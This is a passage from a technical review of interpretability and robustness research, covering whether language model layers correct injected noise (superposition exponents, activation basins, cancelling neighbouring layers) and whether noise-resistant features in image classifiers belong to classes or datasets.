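where the f_i are directions of length 1, w_i is the sensitivity along each, and F converts the sum into a response. The exponent p indicates how strongly the network favours pure directions. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure perturbation to have the same effect. This factor is 1 for p = 2 and about 1.12 for p = 3. It approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit, which is the case of the rounding function.

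If the exponent were 2, the response would depend on a matrix with at most d nonzero eigenvalues. Such a matrix could not favour more than d separate directions over everything else, so it could not single out the features that superposition requires.

The researchers tested six kinds of direction. They expected the first three in the table to approximate features and used the others as controls.

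| Kind of direction | How they obtained it | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 33 most active latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions with the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
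| Principal components | The main directions in which real activations vary | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | Any direction, with equal probability | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The random differences are the strictest control. They have the uneven spread of real activations, which the earlier random vectors lacked, and differ from the contrastive directions only in that the paired texts share no concept. Their exponent stayed close to 2. The evidence is weakest for the MELBO directions, whose interval overlaps those of all three controls.

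The contrastive result replicated in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In Gemma, it held under changes to the disturbed layer, the measured layer, the threshold and the measure of the response. Mean exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

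A single pair would be weak evidence, because a linear network can also respond less to a mixture of two directions if their effects partly cancel. If the network were equally sensitive to both directions and the later changes they caused had a cosine of about −0.09, the measured exponent would be 2.3 even in a linear network. But unrelated effects should reinforce each other as often as they cancel, so cancellation can't easily explain an average exponent above 2 over 318 pairs.

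The effect is consistent but small. If two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 40 degrees, an exponent of 2.3 implies that an even mixture of them breaks it at about 42 degrees. With a hard threshold like the rounding function, the mixture would break it at about 65 degrees. These language models are much closer to treating pure and mixed directions alike than to having a separate threshold for each feature.

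Imperfect directions may hide part of the preference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as units. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the network's true features. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features, similar to the exponent for contrastive directions in language models.

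An exponent above 2 is not proof of error correction in superposition, for two reasons. First, in preliminary work, some of the directions found by searching for a high exponent did not otherwise behave like features. Second, features don't need to overlap to produce the effect, because a rounding function applied to features at right angles would also favour pure directions over mixtures. The test is therefore stronger evidence that language models treat certain directions specially than that there are more of these directions than dimensions.

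Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that error correction might not work along fixed directions. Real activations may lie on or near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and the layers may push a disturbed activation back towards it.

### Basins around real activations

A study by the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities looked for this kind of return. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared activations from natural text with three kinds of artificial ones:

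- Norm-matched activations point in random directions but have lengths like those of natural activations.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different, randomly chosen natural activation.
- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations.

They drew circles around the origin through these activations and ran the points on each circle through one or more layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. At each point, they measured how much the layers lengthened the activation and how far the output moved when they rotated the input slightly. They call a region where small rotations have little effect on the output an attracting basin.

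| Measure | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in length, best layer of each model | AUROC 0.965–0.997 | AUROC 0.990–1.000 |
| Sensitivity at one activation, single layer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Barrier between two activations, several layers | AUROC 0.938–0.984 | AUROC 0.980–0.996 |

Low sensitivity at a point is therefore not unique to natural activations. Natural activations differ from artificial ones in how sensitivity changes between them. On the way from one natural activation to another, sensitivity rises to a peak and falls again, as in the plateau experiments. Two shuffled or Gaussian activations usually share one basin, with no such peak between them. Layers evidently keep the activations of different texts apart, but not artificial activations with similar statistics.

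Growth in length gives the most direct evidence of correction. Natural activations usually get moderately longer at each layer, while Gaussian and shuffled ones get shorter at many layers. If x is the activation and c is what a layer adds to it, then

‖x + c‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x · c + ‖c‖²

The sum x + c is shorter than x only if x · c is below −‖c‖²/2, so to shorten the activation, the layer must add a vector that points partly against it. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Dilution can't explain the shortening either, because it requires the residual stream to grow.

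After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as migration towards natural regions. Dilution could also explain it, since the artificial vector makes up less and less of the stream as layers add ordinary contributions. The maps of growth fit migration somewhat better than dilution, because in Llama a norm-matched activation that began outside a basin entered one almost immediately.

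Basins also affect what a model writes. Researchers can make a model switch from English to Chinese by adding the average difference between Chinese and English activations. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength of this push for each activation so that the activation landed at the least sensitive point of the neighbouring basin. On English web text outside Wikipedia, the steered model's most likely next token was in a non-Chinese script 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed strength. The gap was smaller on Wikipedia, where they had tuned the fixed strength, at 10.6 percent compared with 11.2 percent.

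This result makes it less likely that basins are just a by-product of the measurement. It doesn't connect them to overlapping features, because the basins the researchers identified correspond to whole activations, languages, and the choice between refusing and complying. The study also didn't compare familiar text with unfamiliar text. Its artificial activations have the wrong combinations of coordinates, but activations from an unusual sentence might not.

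### Layers that cancel each other

If layers correct errors, some of them should subtract what earlier layers added. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of this in 2021, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found it on a large scale in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They computed the cosine between different layers' contributions to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the cosine between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. If the two contributions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

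Training produces the cancellation. It was absent from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after 5 percent of its training, began to appear by 21 percent and then grew stronger. It also depends directly on the previous layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer opposed this contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and often added something in the same direction when they removed it, partly restoring it.

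Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian J, averaged with its transpose, to find which parts of a layer's contribution the next layer removes. If v is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, the next layer multiplies the part of a small disturbance along v by 1 + λ. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore means that the layer removes this part completely, and 0.5 means that it makes the part 50% larger. They examined the 50 directions that were strongest in the previous layer's contribution. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5 where neighbouring layers opposed each other, and near 0 where they did not.

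About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative, so the layer weakens a small disturbance along most of the corresponding directions. But it may not shrink random noise overall, because a disturbance along one direction can also produce changes in others.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer activates several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to cancel the wrong ones. At the last digits of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might activate features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Cancellation is more frequent later in long texts, which fits this idea, but they did not test the idea directly. Such a process would correct a provisional interpretation rather than remove the interference between overlapping directions.

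Cancellation between neighbouring layers can't be the general cause of plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and other researchers found plateaus in both families. The cancellation does show that layers can actively remove something from the residual stream, and that a disturbance along certain directions can disappear within one layer.

### Does the noise disappear or only stay out of the answer?

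A stable answer doesn't prove that a model has removed the noise. In the experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, models could identify which of two sentences carried the noise even when it was too weak to disrupt their answers to easy questions. With enough noise, all four models identified the right sentence at least about 80 percent of the time.

The models were not always choosing the noisy sentence, since they would then have answered only about half of the easy questions correctly.

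Some models also retained information about the kind of disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero. With nine labelled pairs of examples in the prompt, Qwen3-32B told the two apart with an average accuracy above 70 percent. Llama3.1-8B and Olmo3.1-32B improved much less.

These results rule out complete erasure only under the experiment's conditions, which are unfavourable to correction. The researchers added fresh noise to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, so even if each layer had removed all the noise it received, its own output would have been noisy again. The tokens of the question could then have picked up that noise through attention.

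A layer might cancel most of a random noise vector but still leave a sign that the activation had been unusual, for instance in the activation's length. The model could then identify the disturbed sentence even though the sentence's features had recovered. To distinguish such a sign from leftover noise, researchers would have to add noise at only one early layer, measure how much of it remains in the sentence's later activations, and then prompt the model to identify which sentence they had disturbed.

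## Do noise-resistant features belong to the classes or to the dataset?

Noise resistance seems to depend on both the classes and the dataset. Deep layers often lose much of what distinguishes new classes, even when the images of those classes resemble the training images in style. The kinds of noise a network resists can also change when the dataset changes but the classes stay the same. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on classification accuracy rather than on noise.

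A feature is class-specific if it responds to members of a class whichever dataset they come from, and dataset-specific if it depends on regularities of one dataset, such as framing, resolution or typical backgrounds. Here, "feature" means a layer's whole activation, except in the passages about single units and directions.

### Four groups of test images

Suppose a network has learned to recognize cats and trucks from one collection of photographs. Its activations resist noise on new cat pictures from that collection but not on tulip pictures from another collection. The tulip pictures differ from the training pictures in both class and dataset, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

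To settle the question, an experiment also needs images of tulips from the training collection and images of cats from elsewhere. The table gives invented relative errors in a deep layer after the same noise injection.

| Test images | Resistance belongs to the classes | Resistance belongs to the dataset | Both contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, training dataset | 5% | 5% | 5% |
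| New classes, training dataset | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Known classes, another dataset | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| New classes, another dataset | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The top and bottom rows are the same in every column, so only the two middle rows can separate the hypotheses. With all four errors, the two effects are simple averages:

class effect = ½ [(e_NT − e_KT) + (e_NO − e_KO)]

dataset effect = ½ [(e_KO − e_KT) + (e_NO − e_NT)]

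K and N stand for known and new classes, and T and O for the training dataset and another one. In the last column, the class and dataset effects are both 5 points. They would also both be 5 points if filtering failed only when class and dataset were both new, with an error of 15 percent in that case and 5 percent in the other three. Researchers should therefore report all four errors as well as the averages.

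Noise may disturb some classes more than others, whether or not the network was trained on them. Training a second network on the held-out classes would control for this, because each class would be familiar to one network and unfamiliar to the other. The images in all four groups (familiar and unfamiliar classes for each network) also need the same cropping and resizing. If the experiment measures probabilities, it should compare images on which the network is equally confident.

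Two results from image classifiers are relevant to the middle rows. When Liang and colleagues held out some of CIFAR-100's classes, ODIN's perturbation hardly improved detection. Kang and colleagues found that alignment with the weights fell on artistic renditions of known classes. Both results hint that the dataset matters more than the classes, but neither study measured how well hidden layers filter noise.

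### New classes from the same dataset

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) tests how far features depend on the classes. The researchers randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, each with about 645,000 images. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on one set, froze its first n layers and trained new layers on top to classify the other set. If this network does as well as one trained entirely on the second set, the frozen features suit both sets of classes.

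Accuracy may drop because the frozen features are specific to the old classes, or because retraining the new layers fails to recover a combination of features that arose only when all the layers trained together. To measure the second effect, Yosinski and colleagues also froze the first n layers and retrained the rest on the old classes.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Freezing three to five layers lowered accuracy even when the classes stayed the same, so most of the loss came from separating layers that had trained together. With six or seven layers frozen, retraining the rest on the same classes nearly restored the original accuracy, so most of the loss with new classes came from features specific to the old ones.

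In this network, then, features depend on the classes mainly near the output. The shallow features could still be specific to ImageNet, because both halves share its sources and style.

A random split also leaves the new classes fairly similar to the old ones. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, and each half gets six or seven. When Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into 551 man-made and 449 natural classes, features transferred less well. A noise experiment should include both kinds of split, because equally high noise resistance on the new half of a random split might only mean that features learned from some classes also suit similar ones.

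### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to follow the loss of information about new classes through the network. In their account, a large image classifier divides into two parts. The shallow layers, the "extractor", produce activations from which a linear probe can separate the classes. The deeper layers, the "tunnel", compress these activations and add little accuracy. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer reached 98 percent of the network's final accuracy.

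Inside the tunnel, activations of the same class moved closer together while the centres of different classes moved apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions in which activations vary appreciably, fell to about ten, the number of classes.

The researchers then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, which mainly tests new classes. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank.

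This kind of compression can increase noise resistance. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions preserves ten directions and erases the rest. Random noise keeps only √(10/512), or 14 percent, of its length. If a known class's activation lies entirely within the ten directions, it passes through unchanged, and the noise falls from 10 percent of the activation's length to 1.4 percent. If only a quarter of a tulip activation's squared length lies within them, the activation keeps half its length, and the relative noise still falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

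By this measure, the layer also filters noise from the tulip. But if tulips and lamps differ only in the erased directions, both now have the same activation, so the activations are more stable but contain no information about the difference between the two classes.

Masarczyk and colleagues also probed a single trained network with several other datasets. For all of them, accuracy began to fall around the seventh layer, where the tunnel starts, so where the drop begins seems to depend on the trained network rather than on the new dataset. This result doesn't show whether new classes or new collections cause the drop. Probe accuracy also measures only what information a layer retains, not how noise would affect it.

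The tunnel effect isn't universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and probed every layer with eight unfamiliar datasets. They measured how much of the best layer's accuracy remained in the last layer before the classifier:

r = 100 × a_p / a_m

where a_m is the best layer's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset and a_p is the last layer's.

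| Tunnel | Accuracy retained, r (%) | Number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Below 80 | 39 |
| Medium | 80 to 90 | 13 |
| Weak | 90 to 95 | 8 |
| Negligible | 95 or more | 4 |

The number of training classes had the largest influence on r, and more classes weakened the tunnel. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average r from 64 to 78 percent. Higher resolution also weakened the tunnel. In one VGG-style network, it covered eight layers with images 32 pixels wide and four with images 224 pixels wide. Among the widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet classification set, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in ResNet-50.

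A network that separates only ten classes can discard almost all other information about a picture, while one that separates a thousand has to keep more. The effect of class on noise resistance may therefore depend on the training set, and a four-group experiment on CIFAR-10 alone could exaggerate it.

### Known classes under new conditions

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, by Uselis and Oh, covers known classes in unfamiliar conditions. They froze trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to each layer using only the original training data, and used some images from the new conditions to choose the best layer. In three of their datasets, the new conditions changed how common certain groups were, such as blond men in celebrity portraits. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its worst group.

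| Dataset | Last layer before the classifier (%) | Best earlier layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The advantage of earlier layers was much smaller when the style of the images changed, at about 2 points for silhouettes and 0.34 points for the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The deepest features therefore seem to depend most on which combinations were common in the training data. Uselis and Oh suggest that the network may have memorized the rare examples instead of learning features that suit them.

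They also measured how strongly each layer reflects the change in conditions:

sens_l = |1 − D_l(train, test) / D_l(train, train)|

D_l is the mean squared distance between the layer-l activations of images from the same group. The score is 0 if test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another. For rare groups, the score was highest in the last layer before the classifier.

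Compression alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the mean squared distance between a group's training activations is 100 in a middle layer and 4 in a deep one. If the new conditions shift the test activations by a length of 2 in both layers and leave their spread unchanged, the squared distance to the training activations rises by 4. The score is then 0.04 in the middle layer and 1 in the deep one, although the shift is the same size. A high score in a deep layer therefore doesn't show that the layers amplified the shift, and we can infer even less from it about random noise.

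Image transformers also lose useful information in deep layers. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, attribute this mainly to differences between the pretraining data and the new data. Probes worked best on activations inside the MLP when the difference was large, and on the normalized output of attention when it was small. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer for a probe gets closer to the input as the difference grows. These findings don't separate the effect of new classes from the effect of new kinds of images, since a new dataset can bring both.

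### Features that identify a dataset

Networks can learn to recognize an image's dataset as well as its class. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to tell apart three large collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp). With a million training images from each, a network identified the right collection for 84.7 percent of new images. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4 percent. Memorization can't explain the result, because accuracy on new images stayed near 33 percent when the three "datasets" were random samples from a single collection.

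Noise-resistant features can be specific to a dataset. A network trained to identify which dataset an image came from was still 75.1 percent accurate when Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 was added to every training and test image. But because this network had trained on noisy images, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary classifiers have such features.

Features that identify datasets also contain some information about classes, so class-specific and dataset-specific features are evidently not entirely separate. Liu and He froze the network that had learned to tell the three datasets apart and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier reached 27.7 percent accuracy, compared with 6.7 percent for a network with random weights. A method designed to learn general features from unlabelled images reached 68.0 percent.

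Much of the difference between collections may be unrelated to what the pictures show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found that the three collections differ in the original size of their images, and that resizing the images to a common size leaves traces. They tested three architectures on the same task.

| Images used for training and testing | ConvNeXt V2 (%) | MViTv2 (%) | EfficientViT (%) |
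|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 84.21 | 86.53 | 85.01 |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels, then enlarged to 224 | 70.91 | 68.36 | 71.64 |
| Only the difference that resizing makes | 88.46 | 89.37 | 88.87 |

The ordinary networks also classified 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. They assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp.

To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a model trained to give different crops of a picture the same activation. They grouped its activations into three clusters without labels. The clusters matched the three collections for only 47 percent of the images, while the same method matched CIFAR-10's ten classes for 82 percent.

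These tests show that resizing matters, but they probably understate differences in content. Shrinking an image removes detail along with the traces of earlier resizing, and the difference between an image and its resized copy still contains edges and texture. Clustering finds the largest divisions among images, which may be between subjects rather than collections. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 activations still identified the collection for 66.9 percent of images.

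In the four-group experiment, switching datasets would usually also change the images' original resolution. Known classes could then seem to lose noise resistance only because the new images were resized differently.

Within a single dataset, a feature specific to that dataset can look specific to a class. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a test by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from every image in several collections. If an algorithm can identify an object from a patch that shows none of it, it must be relying on how the pictures were made. A feature that reflects how the pictures were made would separate the classes in one dataset but could fail completely in another.

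### Why networks learn irrelevant backgrounds

A network can learn a background feature even if it doesn't help to predict the class. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. In their model, an input is

x = Σ_core y z_j m_j + Σ_background z_j m_j

where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the m_j are feature directions at right angles to one another, and the z_j are random strengths between 0 and 1. The background strengths are independent of the class.

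During training, many units come to respond mainly to one class. When such a unit is active for its own class, training strengthens its weights along every direction in the input, including the background. When it is active for the other class, training weakens them. The average change along background direction j is proportional to

E[s a z_j]

where s is +1 for the unit's own class and −1 for the other, and a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not.

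Suppose the unit is active for 90 percent of its own class and 10 percent of the other, and the average background strength is 0.5. If the classes are equally common and the background doesn't affect whether the unit is active, the result is ½ (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2, so the unit learns the background along with its class. In a linear network, a is always 1, so the two terms cancel and the unit doesn't learn the background.

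The theory doesn't cover noise, but a simple example shows what it could mean for the four groups. Suppose a unit's input is the sum of 1.0 from its own class and 0.5 from the training dataset's typical background. In another dataset, the background contributes −0.5. A new class contributes 0, and noise changes the input by 0.15.

| Test images | Output without noise | Change caused by noise |
|---|---|---|
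| Unit's own class, training dataset | 1.5 | 10% |
| New class, training dataset | 0.5 | 30% |
| Unit's own class, another dataset | 0.5 | 30% |
| New class, another dataset | 0 | None |

This unit is specific to both the class and the dataset, and it resists noise best when both are familiar. When the class and dataset are both new, its input is −0.5, so the ReLU sets the output to zero with or without the noise. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that unfamiliar images have the most stable features.

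Experiments on deep networks suggest that contamination occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues added red borders, unrelated to the class, to CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet on them. When visualized, its learned features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) that networks are nearly insensitive to directions that don't help to separate the classes. They measured the margin, which is the shortest distance an input must move within a chosen set of directions to change the predicted class. In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, one direction separated two classes and the others contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction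 and 102 within three random directions at right angles to it.

The two results are compatible if contamination depends on the average strength of the useless features, which was positive in the contamination model but zero in the artificial dataset. When the average of z_j is zero and the background doesn't affect whether the unit is active, E[s a z_j] is also zero, so training doesn't consistently push towards adding the feature. Constant properties of a dataset, such as a typical colour, should therefore contaminate features more easily than random variation around an average.

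Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested real images. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small for low spatial frequencies and large for high ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies and trained new networks on the altered images, this pattern largely reversed. On CIFAR-10, margins were similar at all frequencies. A new network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed was much less sensitive to high-frequency changes but still scored about 90 percent on the test set.

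The CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence that noise resistance depends on the dataset. Both networks learned the same ten classes from the same photographs, and only the fine detail differed, so the classes alone can't determine which disturbances a network resists. But the classes matter, because they determine which details are useful for telling the images apart. The margins describe only the network's decisions, so hidden layers may respond to high-frequency noise even when the predicted class doesn't change.

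### Do class-selective units resist noise better?

Leavitt and Morcos measured a unit's class selectivity with the index

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest has an index of 0.5. An index of 0 means equal responses to all classes, and 1 means a response to only one.

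Reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruption but more vulnerable to adversarial attack, which suggests that class-selective units are not generally the ones that resist noise. Training networks to be robust also changed their selectivity. AugMix, which alters training images to protect against corruption, lowered selectivity, while adversarial training raised it.

Selective networks had smaller input-output Jacobians, so tiny changes in the image changed their outputs less. But their units varied more in how strongly they responded to small changes. In less selective networks, units responded more consistently and perturbations affected more dimensions of the activation. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this gives an attacker more directions to exploit, while natural corruption doesn't target the directions that matter most.

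The index doesn't show that a feature is class-specific across datasets, because it uses test images from the dataset the network was trained on. A unit that detects blue sky could score highly for aeroplanes if most aeroplane pictures in that dataset have a blue sky. Information about a class can also be spread over many units that each have low selectivity.

Zöngür and colleagues split last-layer activations into a part the classifier uses and a part it mostly ignores, choosing the boundary so that both parts had about the same average length on training images. Using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they then scored each part by its cosine similarity to the closest training activations.

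| Part of the activation | AUROC, datasets close to ImageNet (%) | AUROC, datasets far from ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the classifier | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| Mostly ignored | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| Whole activation | 71.8 | 87.8 |

The ignored part was far better at detecting images from distant datasets but slightly worse at detecting images from similar ones. The last layer evidently contains information about the kind of picture, even though the classifier hardly uses it. This fits the idea that activations contain dataset-specific features, but distant datasets also tend to contain new classes, which could explain the result too.

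Noise in the ignored part of the activation barely changes the prediction, even though no layer has removed it. The network therefore resists this noise when resistance is measured at the output, but not when it is measured in the activation. Researchers testing whether noise-resistant features belong to the classes have to specify where they measure resistance, because the output mostly reflects the directions that separate the known classes.

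### What can stability reveal about a feature's meaning?

A feature with the same value for every input is perfectly stable and tells us nothing about any of them. A useful measure therefore compares the effect of noise with the differences between inputs, as G_f does. For two classes and a feature read from one direction, it could be

q = (difference between two class averages)² / variance caused by noise

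Suppose a feature's averages for cats and trucks differ by 2 in the training dataset, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then q is 16. In another dataset, the averages differ by 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so q is 4. Noise moves the feature only a fifth as far in the second dataset, but cats and trucks are harder to tell apart.

If q is low, a later layer can't reliably distinguish the two classes from this direction alone. If q is high, the difference survives the noise, but its cause is still unknown. Cats and trucks may differ along this direction because cats have fur and trucks have wheels, or because the cats in this dataset are usually indoors.

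To find the cause, researchers have to vary the class and the dataset separately, which they can do without adding noise. A class-specific direction separates cats from trucks in both datasets, while a dataset-specific direction separates the two datasets even when all the pictures show cats. Once researchers know what a direction represents, they can inject noise to test whether the network preserves that information equally well in all four combinations of class and dataset.

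Noise experiments can support conclusions about filtering even when we don't know what the features mean. If the same noise causes a larger relative error for known classes when the images come from another dataset, and all the images were prepared in the same way, filtering depends on something besides the class. If the error is larger for held-out classes from the training dataset than for known ones, and this remains true when the two sets of classes are swapped, filtering depends on which classes the network learned. A difference between familiar images and images from both a new class and a new dataset shows only that class, dataset or both matter.
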